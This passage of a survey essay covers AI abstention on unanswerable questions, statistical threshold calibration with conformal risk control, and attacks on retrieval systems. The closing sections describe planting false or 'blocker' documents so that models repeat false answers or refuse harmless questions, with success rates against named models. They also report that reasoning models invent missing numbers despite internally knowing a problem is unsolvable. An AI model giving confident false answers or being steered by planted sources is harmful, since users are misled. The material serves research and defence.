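All these experiments use questions with known answers. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as stated, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which leaves out the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets for *AbstentionBench*. Some rest on false premises, some are ambiguous or lack necessary details, and others concern events after the model's training. They tested 20 models and counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

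Results varied widely between datasets. Models abstained on nearly all questions in one set known for having no known answer, but on almost none of the medical questions that lacked necessary information. Increasing model size hardly helped. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were made from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24 percent on average, including on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted everything but the final question. The models often invented the missing numbers. Allowing one of them to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Some chains of thought contained doubts but still ended in a definite answer. *Answering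 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that such models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating it.

In a series of models released at each stage of training, abstention mostly improved until the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where it declined. The reward used in that stage is a likely cause. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

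These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones behave differently from one another. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models, all using high reasoning effort, 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced each right answer with a wrong one and asked again.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed |
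|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Reasoning models can abstain, and four of these do so often. But removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, so most abstentions were not a response to every option being wrong. They may have been a response to an unfamiliar subject.

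Wilcox and colleagues call every abstention in the middle column false. This is stricter than the usual meaning, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain even when the answer is on the list. Astra had the highest abstention rate and the most reliable answers. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked right may be wrong. The test also doesn't compare reasoning models with versions that lack reasoning training, so it can't show whether the 2025 finding still holds.

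AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, have not steadily improved at abstaining either. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5 abstained in 73.2 percent of the runs where it should have, and the later GPT-5.5 in 67.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 79.4 percent.

### What users prefer

Companies also have a commercial reason not to train a product to abstain too often, because people may not like it. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that it could not know about. One reply admitted this and the other gave false information. The instructions explained the difference, but participants still preferred the false reply in 69.6 percent of 355 choices. In a second experiment, 80 other people had to judge afterwards whether a sentence from the reply they had chosen was true, with a 30-second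 wait if they got it wrong. They preferred the false reply almost as often, 68.3 percent of the time.

Each person made five choices, which the statistical test treated as independent. Even if everyone had made the same choice all five times, the 95 percent confidence interval in the first experiment would run from about 59 to 80 percent, so the majority is probably real. It is less clear what the majority means, because the participants were paid 50 cents, had no use for the information, and rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Someone asking about a drug dose would presumably choose differently.

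Many developers train models on people's choices between replies, so models could learn any preference people have for confident falsehoods. The evidence that this happens is mixed. In the series of models Kirichenko and colleagues examined, preference training mostly improved abstention. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama without giving it documents, preference training slightly increased its wrong answers and cut its right answers from 32 to 21 percent.

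### Why training gives no bound

Training raises a model's average reward on the training questions. Two models could reply identically to all of those questions but differently to a new one, and nothing in the procedure determines which model the developer gets. Results on AbstentionBench differ greatly between kinds of question. The reward also permits errors. Under TruthRL's scoring, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, so even a perfectly trained model could get nearly half of its answers wrong.

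A developer can still freeze the trained model and bound its selective risk by testing it on a random sample of the questions users will ask. But the resulting bound may be too high. If a hospital needs a selective risk of at most 5 percent and measures 15 percent, it has no setting to adjust, because the model decides internally when to abstain. The hospital would have to retrain the model, with no assurance that the new version would meet the target.

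## Setting an abstention threshold with a statistical guarantee

A model trained to abstain has no setting for how cautious it is, but a hospital can adjust a system that uses a confidence score calculated outside the model. This system answers when the score is at least a threshold λ and abstains otherwise, so raising λ makes it more cautious.

Trying several values of λ on questions with known answers and keeping the loosest one with at most 5 percent errors tends to select a value that was lucky on those questions. When Lin and Dong (2026) tried this with a 15 percent target in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, the error rate on new questions exceeded the target in 61 to 72 percent of random splits of the data. A calibration procedure leaves a margin for this luck, which makes it possible to prove a guarantee about future questions. In this section, a "fabricated"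 answer is one that a grader would mark wrong, because the guarantee concerns those answers.

### The procedure

The hospital decides on the highest selective risk it will allow (α = 5 percent), the chance it will accept that the guarantee fails (δ = 5 percent), and a list of candidate thresholds. It then follows these steps:

1. Collect a calibration set by drawing questions at random from those that users ask. None of them may have played a part in training the model or tuning the score.
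2. Run the system on every question with abstention switched off. Record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
3. Take the strictest candidate threshold. Count the answers that score at least that much (the accepted answers, *n*) and the wrong ones among them (*k*).
4. From *n* and *k*, calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk at this threshold, using a formula that gives too low a bound with a probability of at most δ.
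5. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes. Move to the next looser candidate and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the strictest candidate fails, abstain on everything.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 calibration questions:

| Threshold λ | Accepted | Wrong | Measured error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
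| 0.9 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.8 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | Pass |
| 0.7 | 450 | 11 | 2.4% | 4.0% | Pass |
| 0.6 | 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 5.2% | Fail, stop |
| 0.5 | – | – | – | – | Not tested |

The hospital sets λ to 0.7 and can expect to answer about 45 percent of questions. The measured error rate at λ = 0.6 was also below 5 percent, but a system with a true error rate of 5.2 percent would produce a measured rate that low one time in twenty.

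*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) explains why the procedure needs no correction for the number of thresholds it tests. A threshold is unsafe if its true selective risk is above α. The scan accepts the first unsafe threshold on the list with probability at most δ, and it must accept that one to reach any later threshold. The chance of choosing an unsafe threshold is therefore at most δ, however long the list is.

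Instead of stopping at the first failure, a designer can test all *K* candidate thresholds and take the loosest that passes, but each test must then use δ/*K* rather than δ. With 200 candidates and a 5 percent target, a threshold with no errors would need at least 162 accepted answers to pass, up from 59.

Stopping at the first failure can end the scan too early. If the strictest candidate keeps only 20 answers, the bound is about 14 percent even when all 20 are right, so the scan ends immediately. The list should start with a threshold that keeps enough answers to have a chance of passing.

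### What the guarantee covers

Write λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure chooses and *R*(λ̂) for the true selective risk at that threshold. The guarantee is

Pr(*R*(λ̂) > α) ≤ δ

The probability is over the random choice of calibration questions. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The calibration questions and the future questions are independent draws from the same source.
- The model, its instructions, its documents and the scoring method stay the same after calibration.
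- The designer fixes the candidate thresholds and their order without looking at the grades.
- The grades are correct.

These conditions don't require a good score, but with a useless one, the procedure will usually certify no threshold unless the system's overall error rate is already below α.

If the hospital is unlucky with its calibration set, the chosen threshold stays unsafe until someone recalibrates. If 100 hospitals each calibrated their own system with δ at 5 percent, about five could exceed their risk limit, and those hospitals could not tell this from their calibration data.

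### How many answers a guarantee takes

The choice of formula in step 4 makes a large difference. Suppose 10 of 500 accepted answers are wrong and δ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives the bound

*k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)) = 0.02 + √(3.00/1000) ≈ 7.5%

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial bound instead. It is the error rate *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *b*ʲ · (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over *j* = 0, 1, ..., *k*

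The left-hand side is the chance of getting *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers when the true error rate is *b*. For 10 errors in 500 answers, *b* is about 3.4 percent. Hoeffding's bound is so much higher because it allows for the widest possible spread in results, which occurs when half the answers are wrong.

With no errors at all, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This gives the smallest number of accepted answers that can certify a target:

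| Target α | Exact bound, no errors | Exact bound, one error | Hoeffding's bound, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |

Only accepted answers count toward the 3,000, so a system that answers 40 percent of questions would need about 7,500 calibration questions to certify a risk of 0.1 percent, and someone has to find the correct answer to each one. The system also has to be considerably better than its target to have a good chance of passing. Even with a true risk of 0.02 percent, it would get through 3,000 answers without an error only about 55 percent of the time.

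### The minimum abstention rate

More calibration data narrows the margin for luck but can't remove the need to abstain. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers every question, and let *p* be its coverage once it abstains. If the selective risk is at most α, wrong answers that the system gives make up at most α*p* of all questions. The remaining wrong answers must be among the questions it declines, which are a share 1 − *p* of the total. So

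μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives

abstention rate = 1 − *p* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For μ = 30 percent and α = 5 percent, the minimum abstention rate is 0.25/0.95, or 26.3 percent. With 1,000 questions, the system would have to decline 263, all of which it would have answered wrongly, and would give 737 answers, 37 of them wrong. It can abstain this little only if the score ranks every discarded error below every answer kept. Each right answer it discards raises the abstention rate. If the score has no relation to correctness, discarding answers leaves the error rate at 30 percent, and the system can meet its target only by abstaining on everything.

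The formula is a useful first check because a hospital can estimate μ from a modest sample before it builds anything. The hospital can also use it to calculate how much a better model would lower the minimum abstention rate. In Kotte's experiments, the error rate on trivia questions fell from 55 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 27 percent for one with 72 billion. With a 10 percent target, this lowers the minimum from 50 to 19 percent.

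### From Chow's rule to conformal abstention

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, Chow's model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to abstaining, and the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining. If passing a question to a nurse carries a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10 percent.

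Chow's rule limits the risk of each individual answer, which is a stronger guarantee than limiting the average risk. But it requires the true probability of error on every question, which nobody knows for a language model.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv replaced the cost with a target for average risk, partly because costs are hard to state. Their example is the cost of an autopilot's decision to hand control back to the driver. Their method needs a score that ranks answers, but the score doesn't have to be a probability. The method finds a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and divides δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, equally among the steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, they guaranteed an error rate below 1 percent with probability 99.9 percent. The classifier answered 79 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of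 those wrong.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the halving search can miss a good threshold or end at a poor one, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. A stricter threshold may discard right answers and keep a confident wrong one. The scan from strict to loose avoids this problem.

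Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with the calibration cases. The methods assume only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The score is the number of repeated answers that agree with the one the system would give. With *n* calibration questions, the rule takes the loosest threshold for which

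(wrong answers given + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This is much easier to satisfy than the earlier test because it bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, counting abstentions as harmless. With 1,000 calibration questions and α at 5 percent, the rule allows 49 wrong answers. A system that answered only 100 of the questions could pass with 49 of those answers wrong, a selective risk of 49 percent. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so it has no δ to limit how often a particular set leads to a bad threshold.

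Researchers now use the name "conformal risk control" both for rules like this one and for the scan described above. A buyer who sees the name on a product should ask which error rate the guarantee limits.

### How often thresholds pass in practice

Kotte tested how often calibration succeeds, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. Two datasets contained factual questions, two contained multiple-choice questions, and the rest involved extracting names or structured records from text. Combined with up to six confidence scores and targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, they gave 716 configurations. Kotte set δ at 10 percent and compared three bounds:

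| Bound | Certified, of all 716 | Certified, of 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 7 (1.1%) |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 8 (1.3%) |

Bernstein's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's when the results vary little. The betting method starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each answer is right, at odds that would break even on average if the risk were exactly α. If the stake grows tenfold, the risk is very probably below α.

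"High variance" means a variance of at least 0.1. When answers are simply right or wrong, this corresponds to an error rate between about 11 and 89 percent. Most of the successes therefore came from easy tasks. The only dataset with a low average variance tested the extraction of structured records, where the models' average risk was 3 percent. On a set of real Google queries, the models got 80 percent wrong, and Kotte could certify nothing even at a 20 percent target. With a 40 percent target, the best bound certified only 13 percent of the question-answering configurations.

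Kotte attributes the low counts to error rates far above the targets. This is only part of the explanation, since the minimum abstention rate is how much a system must decline, and the remaining answers could still be certified. The scores often ranked answers poorly. The scan may also have ended too early in some cases, because it starts at the strictest threshold that keeps at least 20 answers, and none of the three bounds can certify a 20 percent target from 20 answers, even if all 20 are right.

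On test questions from the same datasets, none of the thresholds that passed exceeded its target in the main experiment, and the betting method had one violation in 409 over five random splits.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, report more success with a method called CIC. They used semantic entropy as the score and tested seven models on trivia and common-sense questions, splitting the data 100 times for each. Trivia error rates without abstention were only 9 to 17 percent, which made the targets easier to reach. At a 5 percent target, Hoeffding's bound gave no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound gave one in every split for four models, which then answered 57 to 72 percent of the questions.

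CIC's theorem gives a finite-sample guarantee, meaning one that holds for a calibration set of any size. It requires a list of *K* thresholds to be fixed in advance and each one to be tested at δ/*K*. The theorem doesn't cover Dong and Shinnou's experiments, because their algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores, tests each at the full δ, and continues after a failure to look for a looser threshold that passes. They justify the full δ by citing fixed-sequence testing, but that method depends on stopping at the first failure.

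Their results also can't show how often the guarantee failed, because they report average error rates over the splits, not the share of splits with an error rate above the target. Most averages were below the target. Adding the stopping rule and a fixed list would easily fix the fault in the procedure, though it would probably reduce coverage slightly.

### Trading certainty for coverage

Lin and Dong's method, A-CRC-QA, gives a weaker, asymptotic guarantee so that it can answer more questions. As the calibration set grows without limit, average selective risk approaches α or less, provided the system keeps answering some share of questions. Lin and Dong state that the guarantee does not apply to a calibration set of fixed size, such as 500 or 5,000.

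They compared it with other rules on questions about short passages and on medical multiple-choice questions, with a 15 percent target and 100 random splits. The ranges cover two models on each dataset:

| How the rule chooses the threshold | Coverage | Splits above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error at most 15% | 56–67% | 61–72% |
| A-CRC-QA | 43–62% | 7–14% |
| Exact binomial bound, δ = 5% | 35–55% | 1–3% |
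| Hoeffding's bound, δ = 5% | 30–49% | 0–1% |

A-CRC-QA answers about seven percentage points more questions than the exact bound but exceeds the target error rate several times as often. With only 100 calibration questions, it exceeded the target in 26 percent of splits on the passage questions and 20 percent on the medical ones. With 1,500, the figures were 12 and 8 percent. That may be acceptable for a trivia app, but a hospital that has to defend its error rate would do better with the exact bound, which provides a finite-sample guarantee with little loss of coverage.

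### Removing claims from long answers

If a long answer contains nineteen true claims and one false one, abstaining on the whole answer discards the nineteen true claims too. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024, deletes doubtful claims instead. It can also weaken a claim, for example by changing "she was born on 4 March 1921" to "she was born in the 1920s", which is more likely to be true.

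The deletion version works like this:

1. A program splits each calibration answer into single claims and gives each claim a confidence score. A grader marks each claim true or false.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true.
3. It sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off.

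With 99 calibration answers and α at 10 percent, the program picks the 90th lowest cut-off. A new answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so the cut-off it needs has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the chosen one. If it is no higher, all the answer's remaining claims are true. Raising the cut-off never adds a false claim, so the argument avoids the difficulty that selective risk causes.

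A single cut-off is equally strict for easy and hard prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses one part of the calibration data to predict from each prompt how strict its cut-off should be, and another part to correct the prediction.

An answer with every claim deleted still counts as successful under the guarantee, so the guarantee must be reported along with how much text remains. Deleting claims can also make an answer misleading even when everything left is true. For example, if an answer recommends ibuprofen and then warns against taking it with a blood thinner, the program might delete the warning and keep the recommendation.

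### One answer and one group

A system can meet a 5 percent bound on average risk even if some of its answers are much more likely than that to be wrong. For example, if 900 answers are certain to be right and 100 each have a 50 percent chance of being wrong, about 50 of the 1,000 will be wrong, which meets the bound.

If errors are concentrated in one subject, a change in the mix of questions can also push the average risk above the limit. Suppose a hospital's question-answering system gets 1 percent of its answers about common conditions wrong and 31 percent of its answers about rare ones. If rare conditions account for a tenth of the answers, the average risk is 4 percent. If they later account for three tenths, it rises to 10 percent, even though the error rate for each subject is unchanged.

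In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of groups, a single abstention threshold exceeded the risk limit in up to 47 percent of trials.

To fix this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each group, such as each subject at each level of difficulty, and fall back on a broader group when the narrow one has no usable threshold. Dividing δ among the groups makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once. On the science questions in ARC Challenge, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, MMLU-Pro, one of these models abstained on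 everything and the other slightly exceeded the limit. The full proof requires separate calibration data for each level of the hierarchy, but the version they mainly tested reuses the same data and has a weaker guarantee.

Group-wise calibration needs enough graded answers in every group. With five groups and an overall δ of 5 percent, each test uses 1 percent, and certifying a 5 percent error rate takes at least 90 accepted answers in each group, all of them correct. A hospital may not see 90 questions a year about a rare disease. Users who don't belong to any of the chosen groups get only the average guarantee.

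### When the questions change

An outbreak of a new disease or new users who write in another language can also change the question mix in ways that no list of groups anticipates. Someone who picks questions to cause errors breaks the condition too. The same problem arises when a system deletes claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists differently phrased questions, a new language model and a new program for splitting answers into claims as changes that can invalidate the guarantee.

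Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a target risk of 10 percent. The transfers went from news to social media, from news to Wikipedia, and from trivia to Google queries. Risk exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly everything. Only four of the transfers involved question answering, and in those, 39 to 56 percent of the answers were wrong.

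Many of the thresholds behind these alarming figures may never have had a guarantee, so the figures probably don't show valid guarantees failing. In a separate summary, Kotte lists no certified threshold at 10 percent for the Qwen models on either calibration dataset, and these models account for 11 of the 16 transfers. The experiment still shows how badly a threshold can perform on unfamiliar questions.

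One reply is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method of this kind in 2021. Adapted to abstention, it changes the threshold after each question:

new λ = old λ + γ(*e* − α)

Here *e* is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it gave a right one or abstained, and γ sets the step size. With γ at 0.01 and α at 5 percent, a wrong answer raises λ by 0.0095 and anything else lowers it by 0.0005. The increases and decreases cancel when one question in twenty gets a wrong answer. Adding up the changes over *T* questions shows that, as long as λ stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share of wrong answers differs from α by at most 1/(γ*T*), which is one percentage point after 10,000 questions.

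Like conformal abstention, this controls wrong answers as a share of all questions. If the system answers only a tenth of the questions, half of those answers could be wrong, and wrong answers would still make up only 5% of all questions.

Kotte reports that online updating also failed on 14 of the 16 transfers at every step size tested. However, the update rule in the paper, both as printed and as described in the text, has the wrong sign. It lowers λ after a wrong answer, which makes the system answer more. The results on the Google queries are consistent with the experiments having used this rule. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 92 percent of those questions and got 73 percent of its answers wrong, whereas a rule with the right sign would have made it abstain on most of them. Kotte also reports that updating reduced violations from 15 to 1 out of 25 when the data changed gradually,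 which is hard to reconcile with the printed rule. Because the experiments may have used the wrong sign, the failed transfers are poor evidence against online updating.

Kotte's other remedy is a monitor that records the outcome of every question, including those the system declined to answer, and permits answers only at thresholds whose past record is good enough. It had no violations on the 16 transfers. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it let the system answer 65 to 97 percent of inputs.

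The monitor's guarantee holds however the questions change, but it covers only the average risk so far, and the next answer may be much riskier. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 past answers were wrong and every new answer is wrong. The running average would reach 5 percent only after about 420 more answers. Because of its safety margin, the monitor would stop the system earlier, but still after many errors.

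Both remedies require feedback that most systems don't get. Online updating requires knowing soon after each answer whether it was right. The monitor requires this information even for answers that nobody saw, which means paying someone to grade them. User complaints are a poor substitute, because people who believe a false answer don't complain.

Grading a random sample takes less work. If a hospital checks 200 answers a week and the risk rises from 2 to 10 percent, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from 4 to 20, which staff would notice within a week or two. Regular checks need to allow for chance, because a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, repeated weekly, would raise two or three false alarms a year.

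### When the grader is wrong

Another program usually grades the answers in a large calibration set, so the guarantee limits the rate of answers that this program would mark wrong. For example, Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so an answer with the wrong year could pass.

Suppose a grader marks 10 of 500 accepted answers as wrong and misses another 15 errors. The hospital would calculate an upper bound of 3.4 percent on the error rate, but the bound is 6.9 percent when all 25 errors are counted. Collecting more calibration questions would not help, because the grader would miss the same share of errors.

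Random grading mistakes tend to increase abstention rather than risk. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims in descriptions of photographs, flipped up to 15 percent of the calibration labels at random. Abstention rose from 25 to 77 percent, and the true risk fell from 5.4 percent to below 0.1 percent. When most claims are true, random flips create more apparent errors than they hide, so the procedure becomes stricter. A grader that consistently favours fluent or familiar answers could make it more lenient.

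Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues deal with this by adding an allowance. Every wrong answer is either marked wrong or missed, so

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + rate of missed errors

They checked 100 answers by hand to see how often automatic graders were wrong. On a dataset with long answers, a word-overlap measure made 45 mistakes, a variant that counted only words from the reference answer made 13, and a language model made 4. They therefore allowed 5 percentage points for the language model's grading errors. This allowance is a share of all questions, so if the system answers only 40 percent of them and all the missed errors are among those answers, the allowance for selective risk is 12.5 points.

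A designer can also correct for a grader's known faults. If the grader flags 90 percent of wrong answers and 2 percent of right ones, and it marks 4 percent of accepted answers wrong, the true error rate *r* satisfies

0.04 = 0.90*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*)

which gives *r* ≈ 2.3 percent. The two rates come from a sample that people have graded, so they are uncertain themselves. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes this uncertainty in the statistical test and finds that having to estimate the rates makes the test considerably weaker than it would be if they were known exactly.

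The grader can abstain too. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model judges an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the answer to a person. The researchers calibrate the threshold on human grades, using the same kind of bound, so that the error rate on the verdicts the model gives stays below a chosen limit with high probability. That guarantee depends on the human grades being right.

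## Attacks on sources and questions

A calibrated threshold limits errors on questions drawn at random, and a logical proof guarantees a true answer only if the stored records are true. An attacker can undermine these guarantees by choosing the questions or tampering with the sources. In this section, "fabricated" means false rather than unsupported, because an answer copied from a forged document is fully supported by that document.

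### Questions chosen to fail

Suppose a hospital's assistant has a true selective risk of 2 percent. Over a year it answers 10,000 different questions and gets 200 of them wrong. Someone who asks only those 200 questions gets a false answer every time. This doesn't breach the statistical guarantee, which covers only questions drawn like the calibration set. If 5 percent of all answers go to this person and the rest go to ordinary users, the overall risk is

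0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%

An attacker who can check the answers finds about one error in every 50 random answers, so collecting 20 errors takes about 1,000 answers. She can then reproduce those errors by asking the same questions, for as long as the system keeps giving the same answers. Lowering the risk from 2 percent to 0.1 percent makes her search twenty times longer but doesn't prevent it.

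An attacker who questions a system to get false answers knows that they are false, so the harm comes from what she does with them. For example, a traveller might keep questioning an airline's chatbot until it grants a refund that the rules don't allow, and then hold the airline to it.

A logical guarantee also covers questions chosen by an attacker, since each answer has its own proof. But if a language model translates the questions into formal queries, the attacker can look for wordings that the model mistranslates. The database-and-calculator machine avoids this by accepting only fixed wordings.

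### Planted documents

An attacker can also plant a false document where a retrieval system will find it and wait for other people to ask about its subject. In an example from *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and a planted passage gives the number as 24. If the model answers "24", the answer passes the support check, and the citation makes it more convincing.

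A large collection offers little protection, because a planted text only has to rank high for one question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On a set of real Google queries, the system then gave the attacker's answer 97 percent of the time.

The models in that experiment are old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted a single passage of at most 100 words and gave each model the five highest-ranked passages. They tried five kinds of attack, and the table gives the success rate of the strongest one in each case.

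| Model | Google queries (NQ) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Bing queries (MS-MARCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 49% | 48% |

Resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. The attack that worked best on GPT-5.2 succeeded only 53 to 57 percent of the time on GPT-5.5, but a different attack succeeded 69 to 91 percent of the time on GPT-5.5. Each figure comes from 100 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

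These rates are probably somewhat too high, because an attack counted as successful whenever the planted answer appeared anywhere in the reply. If the planted answer was 24, the reply "One source says 24, but the correct number is 23" would count. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) separate replies that mention the planted answer from replies that endorse it, and find that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best.

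Comparisons between companies' models are less certain. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a larger benchmark, with 13 attacks and 7 defences, in which systems built on Claude resisted attacks markedly better than others. The two-scenario difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude in *Semantic Chameleon* could easily be chance, so the two results don't really conflict.

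Most researchers run these tests on private collections. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) explains that publishing false material online could affect real users. A few people have tried it on the public web anyway:

- A BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated them, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in an incident database.
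- Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect.
- Chatbots presented an invented disease as real after researchers put out information about it, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes.

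Invented subjects are an easy target because no honest document mentions them, so a system that looks for conflicting sources finds none.

### Documents that force an abstention

An attacker may want the system not to answer. A business owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming, and they did it by planting a "blocker" document among the system's sources. They counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before they added the blocker but not afterwards. In tests on six small, open models, one blocker per question jammed 28 to 73 percent of questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the kind of refusal they aimed for. Jamming is harder to notice than a false answer, because nobody can fact-check a refusal and models often refuse even without an attack.

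That method now works less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, found that it blocked answers to only 20 to 25 percent of questions on GPT-5.2. Their attack plants a document that makes a harmless question look dangerous or legally restricted, so the model's safety training leads it to refuse. On GPT-5.2, this attack blocked answers to 76.3 percent of the Google queries, 68.5 percent of the Bing queries and 94.5 percent of the multi-step questions. Screening new documents for hidden instructions lowered these rates to 73.1, 67.8 and 76.0 percent.

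An attacker doesn't need access to the target system. In one test, GPT-5.2 wrote blocking documents and revised them until they worked on the small open model Llama-3-8B. The same documents then blocked 83.3 percent of the Google queries in a separate system running GPT-5.2. Shafran and colleagues had already found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam. These replies are refusals on grounds of harm rather than admissions of ignorance, but the user gets no answer either way.

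Jamming violates neither soundness nor a bound on selective risk, because abstentions don't count against either. It may also be hard to notice in coverage. If an attacker targets 50 of the 10,000 questions a system receives in a month and blocks answers to 76 percent of those 50, overall coverage falls by less than 0.4 percentage points. An operator would detect jamming better by keeping a list of important questions that the system can answer and asking them again every day.

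Abstention can also make a poor defence look good. Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the attacker's false answer appears. A system that always abstains gets the best possible rate, zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on an assistant for construction regulations, tested seven configurations, and six met its target for this rate. Defences that changed how the model writes its answers met the target by refusing most questions, which lowered accuracy by 58 to 74 percentage points when nobody was attacking.

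Defences that changed the search succeeded by favouring documents on an approved list, and they still answered nearly every question. They did not measurably reduce performance in the test without attacks, but every document in that test was on the list. Performance might drop more in a collection where some useful documents are not listed.

A defence can cause the error it is meant to prevent. Dahal and Xiong ran the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. Some defences produced the attacker's answer on questions where the undefended system had not.

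### Pushing a system to answer

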